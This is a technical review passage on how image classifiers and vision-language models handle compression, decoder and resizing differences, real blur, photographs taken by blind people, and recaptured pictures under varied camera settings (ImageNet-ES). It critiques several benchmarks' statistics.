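Many pictures no longer start as JPEGs. iPhones save photographs as HEIC, which uses HEVC video compression, and WebP and AVIF also come from video formats. These codecs predict each block from its neighbours and store only the difference, choose block sizes to suit the content, and then smooth the edges between blocks. Strong compression therefore tends to produce smeared texture instead of a grid of squares. Video codecs also predict blocks from earlier frames, so an error in one frame can carry over into later ones. Learned codecs use one neural network to encode the picture and another to reconstruct it.

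In *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023) tested four codecs that ImageNet-C doesn't include: WebP, BPG (which is based on the same method as HEIC) and two learned codecs. The original ImageNet files average 5.2 bits per pixel. The strongest compression setting used 0.1, which leaves about 2.3 kilobytes for a picture of 500 by 375 pixels.

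Swin-T, a small vision transformer, correctly classified 81 per cent of the original ImageNet pictures and 59.5 per cent after BPG compressed them to 0.1 bits per pixel. To test whether the drop came from lost information or from the network's unfamiliarity with compressed pictures, Janeiro and colleagues trained it for 30 more epochs on pictures compressed the same way. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent, so unfamiliarity explained at least 63 per cent of the drop.

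The ranking of the codecs depended on the task. BPG did the least harm in classification. In object detection on COCO, BPG and WebP were much worse than the learned codecs, and a detector retrained on BPG images still did worse than one that had not been retrained did on images from the learned codecs. BPG was again the worst in segmentation, although the segmentation model used the same backbone as the classifier. Accuracy under one codec may therefore not reliably predict accuracy under another, even for the same network design.

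*A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) found that segmentation models largely kept their accuracy at JPEG qualities above 90 and lost it steadily below that. Classifiers and detectors also lost accuracy as quality fell. The platforms' settings of 61 to 92 mostly lie just below 90, in a range that ImageNet-C does not cover.

### Different software, different phones

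A classifier's input is the pixels that a decoder produces from the JPEG file, and decoders differ slightly. Some use a faster, less exact version of the cosine transform. Resizing routines differ much more. *SysNoise* (2023) tested more than 20 networks with four decoders and 11 resizing methods. It trained each network with one set of tools and tested it with others.

ResNet-50 scored 76.4 per cent with matching tools. It lost 0.98 points on average when the decoder changed and 0.75 when the resizing changed, with a worst case of 1.69. Larger networks generally lost less. MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost 4 points on average and 9.3 at worst when only the resizing changed. For comparison, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, gained 1.7 points.

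Resizing methods with the same name can work differently in different libraries. In another test in *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with "bilinear" resizing from Pillow, a Python image library, scored 76.6 per cent when tested with the same routine and 75.3 per cent with "bilinear" resizing from OpenCV, another library. It scored 72.2 per cent with a Pillow routine that picks the nearest pixel.

Training methods that improve results on ImageNet-C reduced the accuracy lost when the decoder changed but increased the accuracy lost when the resizing method changed. Choosing the resizing method at random during training worked better, and the network's accuracy was then between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of the six methods tested. Differences in accuracy understate how many answers change, because newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones.

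In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) counted how often a network's answers changed between phones. They mounted five phones in front of a monitor in a darkened room, displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and photographed each picture with every phone from five angles. MobileNetV2 then classified all the photographs. They called a picture unstable if the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's.

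Accuracy was similar on all phones, between 59 and 64 per cent, but 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures were unstable. To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues took raw photographs from two of the phones and changed one thing at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy (%) | Unstable pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 100, 85 or 50 | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF (the iPhone's format) | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.7 |
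| Program that converted the raw image | 50.0 and 54.8 | 14.1 |

In a separate test, five phones classified the same stored files, and only 0.64 per cent of the answers were unstable. Two of the phones decoded JPEGs differently from the other three. With lossless PNG files, all five phones agreed.

The row for JPEG quality shows a limit of ImageNet-C's scoring. Accuracy was slightly higher at quality 50 than at quality 100, so the error rate would show no damage. Yet the network's answer changed between right and wrong on one picture in thirteen. The network usually had low confidence on these pictures, so a small difference in pixels was enough to change the answer. The percentages come from one small network and only five kinds of object, and a larger network would probably be more stable.

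### Does training on simulated compression help?

Janeiro and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by training on compressed images, but they trained a separate network for each codec and strength and tested it on images compressed the same way. Their result therefore applies when the compression is known in advance. It doesn't show that training on one codec helps with another, or with several applied in sequence.

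*Fake or JPEG?* comes closer to testing a mismatch between training and test compression. It retrained detectors of AI-generated images only on JPEGs of quality 96. On test images compressed at quality 95, retraining raised their score from 53.9 to 67.2 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. At quality 60, it raised their score from 50.6 to 55.1 per cent. The benefit shrank quickly as the test compression moved away from that used in training.

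Cidon and colleagues came closest to a test on real devices. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on the Samsung's photographs, with a penalty whenever its answer changed between a photograph and a distorted copy. When the distortions were random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality, the share of pictures that were unstable between the Samsung and the iPhone fell from 6.6 to 4.5 per cent. With Gaussian noise instead, it fell to 4.8 per cent.

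All the published percentages are close to multiples of 0.3, which suggests a test set of only about 330 pictures. If so, the score for training with JPEG-and-colour distortions differs from the score for plain noise by one picture, and from the score for training without the penalty by about seven. The simulated distortions probably helped with real differences between phones, but the experiment can't show that JPEG contributed.

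## Do corruption-hardened classifiers do better on badly taken photographs?

Researchers know exactly how a synthetic corruption changed a picture, but nobody controls the damage in real photographs, which often have several kinds at once. Classifiers receive such photographs in actual use, so testing on them shows directly whether training against synthetic corruption helps. Two groups of researchers have disagreed about whether it does.

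### The dispute

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, including 86 designed or trained for robustness, on both synthetically altered and unaltered images. The unaltered images came from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied poses and settings), videos, and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified). They concluded that robustness methods offered "little to no improvement" on the unaltered images. Training on much more data helped slightly on several of the sets. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

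However, the researchers who assembled these sets weren't looking for badly taken photographs, and tests on mostly sharp pictures can't show how well a method protects a classifier from blur. Taori and colleagues also write that some individual corruptions might predict results on natural pictures, even though the average over many corruptions doesn't. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most of the 38 corruptions they tried, but models trained on those two corruptions improved little.

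An early version of their paper appeared in late 2019, and Hendrycks and his co-authors responded to it in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with four new test sets and a training method called DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each training picture through a neural network that outputs another picture, such as one built to compress images or increase their resolution. It alters the network as it runs by setting some of its weights to zero, reversing their signs or scrambling its internal signals. The resulting picture is distorted, but people can still recognise the object in it. The classifier then trains on the original and distorted pictures together.

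AugMix, an earlier method, randomly combines simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. Neither method uses any of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so a classifier trained with either one doesn't see them before the test.

One of the new test sets, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues report that a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 11.2 points higher on it than its clean accuracy would predict. Training on artificially altered pictures can therefore help on unaltered ones. But these renditions aren't damaged photographs, and the test set most relevant to cameras is much smaller.

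### Photographs that people called blurry

Hendrycks and his co-authors found the 1,000 photographs in Real Blurry Images by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry". The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier got wrong. All the classifiers are versions of ResNet-50 except ResNet-152, which is a deeper network.

| Classifier | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C's four blurs | Real Blurry Images |
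|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise added in training | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Training pictures repainted in the style of artworks | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| Added layers that relate distant parts of the picture | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| First trained on about ten times more data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
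| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Trained on deliberately misleading pictures | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Every method that reduced errors on the simulated blurs also reduced them on the real ones, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix was best on both. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading pictures, increased errors on both.

Differences in the classifiers' overall accuracy don't explain this agreement. Errors on simulated and real blur correlate at 0.94 across nine classifiers, excluding the adversarially trained network, which is far less accurate than the others. Errors on clean images correlate with errors on real blur at only 0.25. The nine have similar clean accuracy, so the comparison largely avoids the statistical problem illustrated by the five imaginary classifiers. Nine classifiers is a small sample, but this is some of the best evidence that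 a synthetic corruption can predict results on real photographs.

The improvement is smaller on real blurs than on simulated ones, however. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together cut error by 20 points on ImageNet-C's blurs and by 7 on real ones. Across the nine classifiers, those with 10 points less error on simulated blur tended to have about 3 points less on real blur.

The set is also too small to rank classifiers with similar error rates. With 1,000 pictures, each error rate is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. The error counts of DeepAugment, ResNet-152 and AugMix are one picture apart, so their order is not meaningful. The 7-point gap between ordinary training and the best method is too large to be due to chance in which pictures the search returned.

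The search also determined what kind of blur the set contains, because it found only photographs that someone had chosen to upload and had described as blurry. People rarely upload pictures in which the object is unrecognizable, and they rarely mention slight blur. Some of the blur may be deliberate, as when a photographer follows a racing car with the camera.

The photographs in Real Blurry Images have no sharp versions, so the 35-point difference between ResNet-50's errors on them and on clean ImageNet can't be attributed entirely to blur. The pictures, which come from Flickr, may also show their objects from odd angles or in the background. ImageNet-ES avoids this problem because it contains photographs of the same displayed pictures taken under many camera settings.

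These results bear on only the four blur corruptions of the 15 in ImageNet-C. They are too narrow to support the conclusion Hendrycks and his co-authors draw from them, that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". For street scenes, scores in synthetic fog predicted scores in real fog poorly, which is a reason not to extend the conclusion to weather.

### An older Street View camera

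The same paper also tests a change of camera. Google Street View records which camera system took each picture, so Hendrycks and his co-authors could train a classifier on shop fronts photographed with a newer system and test it on pictures from an older one. The classifier chose among 20 kinds of business, such as bakery or pharmacy. Its 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019.

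| Training of the ResNet-50 | Errors with the new camera (%) | Errors with the old camera (%) | Errors in France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Repainted pictures | 29.9 | 31.3 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.4 |

With ordinary training, the error rate was only 1.4 points higher on photographs from the older camera, and chance could account for most of that difference. AugMix lowered errors slightly with both cameras but left the difference at 1.4 points. DeepAugment had helped a lot with blurry photographs, but here it made the classifier worse on every test. The error rate doubled on French shop fronts, and no training method made much difference to that.

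The test shows that a classifier can withstand a change from one good camera to another, and that a change of country can matter far more. It doesn't show that classifiers withstand poor cameras. The researchers found no obvious, consistent sign of the older camera in its pictures, so the training methods had little damage to counteract.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people use the phone app VizWiz to send photographs to sighted helpers and find out what is in front of them. The photographers can't check whether a picture came out well. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) collected 39,181 of these pictures for *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* and asked crowdworkers to name the flaws in each. The photographers wanted an answer about a real object, so nobody selected the pictures for looking interesting or for having a particular kind of damage.

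*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) turned part of this collection into a test for ImageNet classifiers. The test, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photographs and 200 object categories. Crowdworkers marked every listed object they could see, and a classifier's answer counted as correct if it named any of them. Accepting any visible object is fairer than using a single label, as ImageNet does, because about a third of the pictures show more than one of the objects.

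The table shows how much accuracy 100 classifiers typically lost on each kind of flawed picture, compared with pictures without flaws. The last column shows the results for VOLO, the most accurate of the 100.

| Flaw | Photographs | Typical loss (points) | VOLO's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,949 | – | 59.7 |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 | 55.4 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 | 56.9 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 | 54.7 |
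| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 | 53.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 | 49.6 |
| Obstructed | 169 | 17.5 | 40.8 |

Rotation and obstruction reduced accuracy the most, and ImageNet-C simulates neither. Blur, which accounts for four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, reduced it relatively little. The figures for dark, overexposed and obstructed pictures are imprecise because there are so few such pictures. For dark pictures, the uncertainty in accuracy is about plus or minus 6 points, which is larger than the measured loss.

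The flaws also overlap. The 5,193 flawed photographs carry 8,171 flaw labels, so a blurred picture is often badly framed as well, and the table can't separate their effects. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) uses a statistical model to estimate the contribution of each flaw separately for versions of CLIP.

The flawed and unflawed groups overlap, because a photograph counts as unflawed if at least two of five crowdworkers found nothing wrong with it and as flawed if at least two named a flaw. Only 7,147 photographs have these labels, but the two groups add up to 9,142, so at least 1,995 photographs belong to both. This overlap probably makes the measured losses too small.

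VizWiz photographs are difficult mostly for reasons other than flaws. VOLO scored 87.0 per cent on ImageNet, 59.7 per cent on the unflawed VizWiz pictures, and another 8 points lower on the flawed ones. Photographs taken by blind people differ from ImageNet's in what they show and how they show it, and training against noise or blur wouldn't be expected to help with that.

To test whether hardening helped with flawed photographs, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari sorted the classifiers into 30 ordinary ones, 60 that used a robustness method and 10 trained on more data. They then measured each group's effective robustness, which is its average distance from a fitted line, in percentage points.

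| Scores used to predict | Scores predicted | Ordinary | Robustness methods | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All VizWiz pictures | −1.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Unflawed VizWiz pictures | Flawed VizWiz pictures | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Flawed VizWiz pictures | 0.1 | −0.2 | 4.6 |

They conclude that robustness methods provided no robustness on these photographs, but the first row suggests a small qualification. Its averages, weighted by group size, nearly cancel out, so the researchers apparently fitted the line to all 100 classifiers instead of only the ordinary ones. Most of the 100 use robustness methods, so the line mostly follows those classifiers, and their distance from it is bound to be small. Compared directly with ordinary classifiers at equal ImageNet accuracy, the classifiers that use robustness methods did 1.4 points better.

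The second row is the better test of image damage because blind photographers took both sets of pictures. The advantage over ordinary classifiers there was only about 0.3 points. Extra training data helped with VizWiz pictures in general but hardly reduced the drop in performance from unflawed to flawed ones.

These results seem to contradict those on Real Blurry Images, but the group of 60 classifiers combines adversarial training, which added 13 points of error on the Flickr photographs, with methods that alter the training pictures, which removed up to 7. An average near zero could hide a real benefit from DeepAugment or AugMix, and separate averages for the two kinds of method would show whether it does. The test sets also differ, since every Flickr photograph is supposed to be blurry, while the flawed VizWiz pictures are more often badly framed than blurred.

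Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also compared 90 classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-C with their accuracy on VizWiz pictures with similar flaws. Classifiers that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet-C's blurs scored on average 4.2 points higher on blurred VizWiz pictures, close to the 3 points on the Flickr photographs. The corresponding increase was 6.9 points for brightness and 5.6 for all corruptions together. Weak classifiers scored about as well on the flawed photographs as on ImageNet-C, but strong ones, which a buyer would be most likely to choose, scored up to 24 points lower.

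They suspect that robustness methods are over-optimised for ImageNet-C's corruptions. But classifiers that use these methods did about as well on the photographs as their ImageNet-C scores predicted, lying only 0.2 points below the line in the third row.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many current systems answer questions about a picture or describe it in words, rather than choosing from a list of categories. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 such models on 33 kinds of image damage, using 1,485 questions. A program added 25 kinds, including noise, JPEG compression and lost blocks of data. The other eight arose when the picture was taken, for example from very bright or dim light, camera shake, or an object in front of the lens.

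To produce the real damage in R-Bench, the team drove a small wheeled robot with a camera through buildings, streets and garages. They took a good picture, then immediately disturbed the scene or the camera and took another. R-Bench therefore has the clean versions that Flickr and VizWiz pictures lack. But because the team staged the damage and discarded pairs that differed too little, R-Bench can't show how often such damage occurs or how severe it usually is.

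Li and colleagues scored each model in two ways. Let *G* be the correct answer, *C* the model's answer for the clean picture and *D* its answer for the damaged one, and let *S* rate the agreement between two answers from 0 to 1. Then

$$R_{\text{absolute}} = S(G, D), \qquad R_{\text{relative}} = S(G, C)\; S(C, D)$$

The relative score is meant to reward stable answers, but it also rises with clean accuracy. A model with 0.8 clean accuracy and 0.9 stability scores 0.72, higher than the 0.60 of a perfectly stable model with 0.6 clean accuracy.

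Most models scored lower on the damage that arose during capture than on the damage a program had added. GPT-4o, the best of the 20, had these absolute scores, compared with those of people who answered the same questions:

| Kind of damage | GPT-4o | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real light, obstacles and shaking | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.096 |
| Blur | 0.604 | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Noise | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.062 |
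| Brightness | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.063 |
| Colour | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.046 |
| Spatial errors, such as lost blocks | 0.651 | 0.686 | 0.035 |
| Compression | 0.666 | 0.684 | 0.018 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models had seen compressed and partly masked pictures in training, but not obstructed lenses or shaking cameras. That may be true, but people also scored low on the pictures with real damage, so part of the difference probably comes from harder pictures or questions. The robot's scenes needed new questions, while many of the other pictures came from existing tests.

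Sorting the same results by stage weakens the case that real damage is especially hard for the model. GPT-4o scored 0.030 below people on faults in the camera and 0.047 below on disturbances in the scene, but 0.088 below on simulated decoding errors. The human scores are also rough, because the team tested only five people and left out the best and the worst. People scored 0.671 on mild damage and 0.672 on severe damage, although the team defined severe damage as strong enough to mislead people.

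Comparing the models is more useful for judging simulations. Li and colleagues correlated the models' rankings across the seven stages, and the ranking on camera faults was among those that agreed least with the rest. Someone who chose a model by its scores on simulated damage could therefore pick a poor one for a robot with a dirty lens. But camera faults account for only four of the 33 kinds of damage, or about 180 questions, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

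Later benchmarks for vision-language models have mostly returned to simulated corruptions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models on 19 corruptions at five severities. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) follows ImageNet-C's approach and adds corruptions such as watermarks, borders and resizing artifacts. *RoboStressBench* (2026) is closer in subject to R-Bench, as it covers physical disturbances in the scenes where robots work.

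Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, applied 40 simulated corruptions and checked one of them, motion blur, against real damage. They added synthetic motion blur at severity 2 to 4,913 sharp pictures from RealBlur, then used FID, where lower means closer, to compare both the sharp and the synthetically blurred pictures with really blurred ones. The sharp pictures scored 22.9 and the synthetically blurred pictures scored 15.9. The researchers call this "a faithful approximation of real-world effects".

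The figures don't support such a strong claim. FID is a squared distance, so the distances themselves are about 4.8 and 4.0. Adding synthetic blur therefore brought the sharp pictures only about a sixth of the way towards those with real blur. Qiu and colleagues write that the gap between synthetic and real corruptions "remains uncertain". They plan to add real pictures from collections such as RealBlur and SIDD, with questions that GPT-4o drafts and people correct.

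Reported progress on R-Bench itself should also be read with caution. *Robust-U1* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a clean version of the damaged picture, then reasons from both. It scored 0.740 overall on R-Bench, against 0.635 for GPT-4o in the original test. But GPT-4o did better on mildly damaged pictures in both multiple-choice questions (0.818 against 0.735) and short answers (0.718 against 0.707). The new model's lead comes from captions, where it scored 0.827 on mild damage and GPT-4o scored 0.424. People averaged only 0.425 on captions in the original test, so the later paper almost certainly scored captions differently.

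## What happens when the same pictures are photographed again under different camera settings?

With the blurry Flickr photographs and the VizWiz pictures, nobody can say exactly how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy comes from the camera. Recapture removes that doubt. A researcher displays or prints a labelled picture and photographs it many times with a fixed camera, changing only the camera settings and the lighting. The object, its pose, the background and the label stay the same, so if a classifier recognises the picture in one capture and fails on the next, the change of settings or light must be the cause.

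Recapture also degrades the image in the same order as ordinary photography, from lens to sensor to software. But the subject is a flat copy of a finished photograph, so a wide aperture can't blur only the background, a slow shutter can't blur moving objects, and a street lamp is no brighter than the white of the screen or paper. Recapture therefore mainly tests exposure, noise and camera processing.

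### Photographing a screen in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used this method to build ImageNet-ES, where ES stands for environment and sensor. They took 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-category subset of ImageNet, and showed them one at a time on a 55-inch television in a room lined with blackout fabric. A full-frame Canon camera stood one metre away, and two ceiling lamps were either on or off.

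For 1,000 of the pictures, a computer set the camera to 64 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. For the other 1,000, which form the test set, it used the 27 combinations of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5.0, f/9.0 and f/16). The camera also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure. Doing this under both lighting conditions produced 202,000 captures. Three people checked every picture's captures for wrong crops, missing images and wrong labels.

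### Brightness matters more than noise

The brightness *B* of a capture depends on all three settings. If *t* is the exposure time and *N* the f-number, which is larger for smaller openings, then

$$B \propto \frac{\text{ISO} \times t}{N^2}$$

*B* differs by a factor of about 164,000 between the darkest and the brightest of the 27 test settings. Baek and colleagues published the accuracy for each setting, and the table shows eight of the settings with the lamps on. The brightness column is calculated from the formula and scaled so that the brightness at ISO 250, 1/60 second and f/5.0 is 1. The last column shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

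| ISO | Shutter (s) | Aperture | Relative brightness | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | Hardened ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/16 | 1/171 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/9.0 | 1/54 | 18.9 | 54.7 |
| 250 | 1/1000 | f/5.0 | 1/17 | 57.9 | 72.5 |
| 250 | 1/60 | f/5.0 | 1 | 79.0 | 83.6 |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 | f/9.0 | 1.2 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| 250 | 1/4 | f/5.0 | 15 | 49.1 | 66.4 |
| 16,000 | 1/60 | f/5.0 | 64 | 16.5 | 36.7 |
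| 16,000 | 1/4 | f/5.0 | 960 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When the 27 combinations of camera settings are sorted from darkest to brightest, the ordinary network's accuracy follows a nearly smooth curve, rising to a plateau of about 79 per cent and then falling. The three camera settings therefore affect accuracy mainly through brightness, and ImageNet-ES mostly tests networks on pictures that are too dark or too bright.

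The fourth and fifth rows also offer a rare comparison of a classifier's accuracy at low and high ISO on the same labelled pictures. The two captures are almost equally bright, but the one at ISO 16,000 received a 54th of the light, so shot noise alone makes its signal-to-noise ratio about seven times lower. The network scored 79.0 per cent at ISO 250 and 79.3 per cent at ISO 16,000. With the lamps off, the figures were 78.7 and 76.9 per cent.

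Noise lowered accuracy more in slightly darker captures. With the lamps on, accuracy was 78.1 per cent at ISO 250, 1/60 second and f/9.0, but 73.5 per cent at ISO 16,000, 1/1000 second and f/16, although the second capture was a little brighter. Real noise at a very high ISO therefore lowered this network's accuracy by between zero and about 5 percentage points. That fits the earlier estimate that camera software and shrinking the image remove most fine grain before a classifier receives the picture. Noise might lower accuracy more on a phone.

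### Fine-tuning on altered files and on real captures

Baek and colleagues then tested whether training on digitally altered pictures helps with real captures. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for ten more passes on the originals of the 1,000 validation pictures. In half of the experiments, they replaced half of these pictures with real captures. They left out camera settings that changed the pictures beyond recognition, identified by an average LPIPS distance above 0.8.

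Every version used random crops, resizing and flips. The basic alterations changed colours and reduced the number of tones, and the advanced ones were DeepAugment and AugMix. All figures are percentage accuracies on the same 200 categories.

| Additional training changes | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
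| Basic and advanced | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Real captures and basic | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Real captures, basic and advanced | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the basic alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. Someone choosing between the two networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have picked the one that did slightly worse on real captures. Adding real captures, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points.

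The small loss on ImageNet-ES may be due to chance, since Baek and colleagues report only one figure for each version and don't estimate how much it would vary if they retrained the network. It is safer to conclude that DeepAugment and AugMix didn't help in this test than that they did harm.

The test also gave them little chance to help. With batches of 256 pictures, ten passes over 1,000 pictures amount to about 40 weight updates, unless DeepAugment's distorted copies counted as extra pictures. Training a network on ImageNet from scratch takes hundreds of thousands. This short run was enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet-C, but a longer one might also have changed how the network handles bad exposure.

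The gain from real captures is probably somewhat overstated. The training and test captures show different pictures at different ISO settings and shutter speeds, but they share the same television, camera and room. The network may have learned how that television looks as well as how to cope with bad exposure. A fairer test would use another camera and a subject that isn't a screen.

Baek and colleagues also write that real captures made the network more robust on ImageNet-C. Accuracy there rose by 0.8 points without digital alterations and by 0.5 with all of them, but fell by 0.3 with only the basic ones. These differences are too small to support the claim.

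It is also uncertain how much damage the training captures should contain. The network trained on real captures without digital alterations scored 53.9 per cent on ImageNet-ES when the researchers admitted only captures with an LPIPS below 0.6, 55.8 per cent with the limit at 0.8, and 56.3 per cent with the limit at 1.0. The researchers describe the last increase as harmful, but it slightly raised the score on ImageNet-ES.

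### A hardened network that did better

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the fine-tuning test. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4 per cent on ImageNet-ES, averaged over all 27 manual settings, while the ordinary version scored 50.2 per cent. Under automatic exposure, they scored 53.3 and 32.2 per cent respectively.

Baek and colleagues list the hardened network as trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection about ten times larger than the usual one, so the extra data could explain its advantage. But this may be a mistake. They tell users on the code page for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* to download this network from the ImageNet-R repository. Hendrycks and his co-authors report the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and the one first trained on ten times more data as separate models. If Baek and colleagues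 used the DeepAugment and AugMix network, most of the 11-point gain probably comes from the altered training pictures.

The gain was also far larger on badly exposed captures than on good ones. In the table of camera settings, the hardened network was only 3 to 5 points better at normal brightness, but 36 points better on captures 54 times too dark and 20 points better on captures 64 times too bright. Both networks failed on the brightest captures, in which nearly all detail had presumably turned white.

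The results of the two experiments can both be correct, since one tested about 40 training updates on 1,000 pictures and the other tested a network that had seen altered pictures throughout its training. The second result is more relevant to buyers because they would normally use a fully trained network. The hardened ResNet-50 also did best on the blurry photographs from Flickr, so the evidence for a benefit on real damage covers both blur and exposure.

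### Large models, automatic exposure and the best setting

Baek and colleagues tested 11 ready-made networks, seven of which are in the table. OpenCLIP-h is an openly available relative of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2-g was trained on 142 million pictures without labels. The best setting is the single combination of camera settings and lighting that gave each network its highest accuracy.

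| Network | Original pictures (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | Average of manual settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
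| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Under automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points and DINOv2-g only 10. Large networks trained on varied data were the most robust, as they also were on the VizWiz pictures. Across the 11 networks, accuracy on the original pictures has a correlation of about 0.91 with average accuracy under the manual settings, so the original pictures alone would have predicted most of the ranking. The main exception is the hardened ResNet-50, which was among the weakest on the original pictures but did better on the captures than ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B0.

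Surprisingly, automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most networks, even though many of the manual settings are absurd. Baek and colleagues explain that cameras choose an exposure that looks good to people, and that classifiers may work better with another. A simpler explanation is that the camera made the picture too bright. The researchers had set it to measure light over the entire frame, so in a dark room the area around the picture would push it towards a longer exposure or a higher ISO. All 11 networks did slightly worse under automatic exposure with the lamps off, when the surroundings were darker, which fits this explanation.

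On the brightness scale above, ResNet-50's 32.2 per cent corresponds to captures roughly 30 times too bright or 20 times too dark. An ordinary photographer would notice and correct either error at once, so the figure is a poor guide to how ResNet-50 handles well-metered photographs.

Accuracy at the best setting is a better measure of the loss caused by recapture itself. At that setting, ResNet-50 lost about 6 points and OpenCLIP-h lost none. Baek and colleagues point out that EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting, with 83.8 per cent, beat OpenCLIP-h under automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 120 times larger. But only the smaller network was at its best setting in that comparison. The researchers also found each best setting by checking the test results, which a camera in use can't do.

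### Printed pictures and cameras that adjust themselves

A television emits its own light, so switching the lamps on or off barely changed the pictures. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using printed photographs or real objects instead. A year later, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed photographs. The researchers printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC, fixed each one to a board with magnets, and photographed it from 28 centimetres away with the same camera and 27 manual settings as before. They used six lighting conditions that varied the strength and direction of the light. The set has 192,000 captures, including five automatic shots of each picture in each condition. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adjusting cameras for models that process pictures and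 text, describes the printed version as the more realistic of the two under ambient light.

The paper also introduces Lens, a method that chooses camera settings for a particular classifier. The camera photographs the scene with several settings, the classifier processes every capture, and the system keeps the one with the highest confidence, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any category. Lens needs no labels or retraining. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of 12 networks, which scored 90.7 on the original pictures.

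| How the camera settings were chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| At random from the 27 manual settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed manual setting for everything | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| The best setting for each picture and network | 95.4 | 77.3 |

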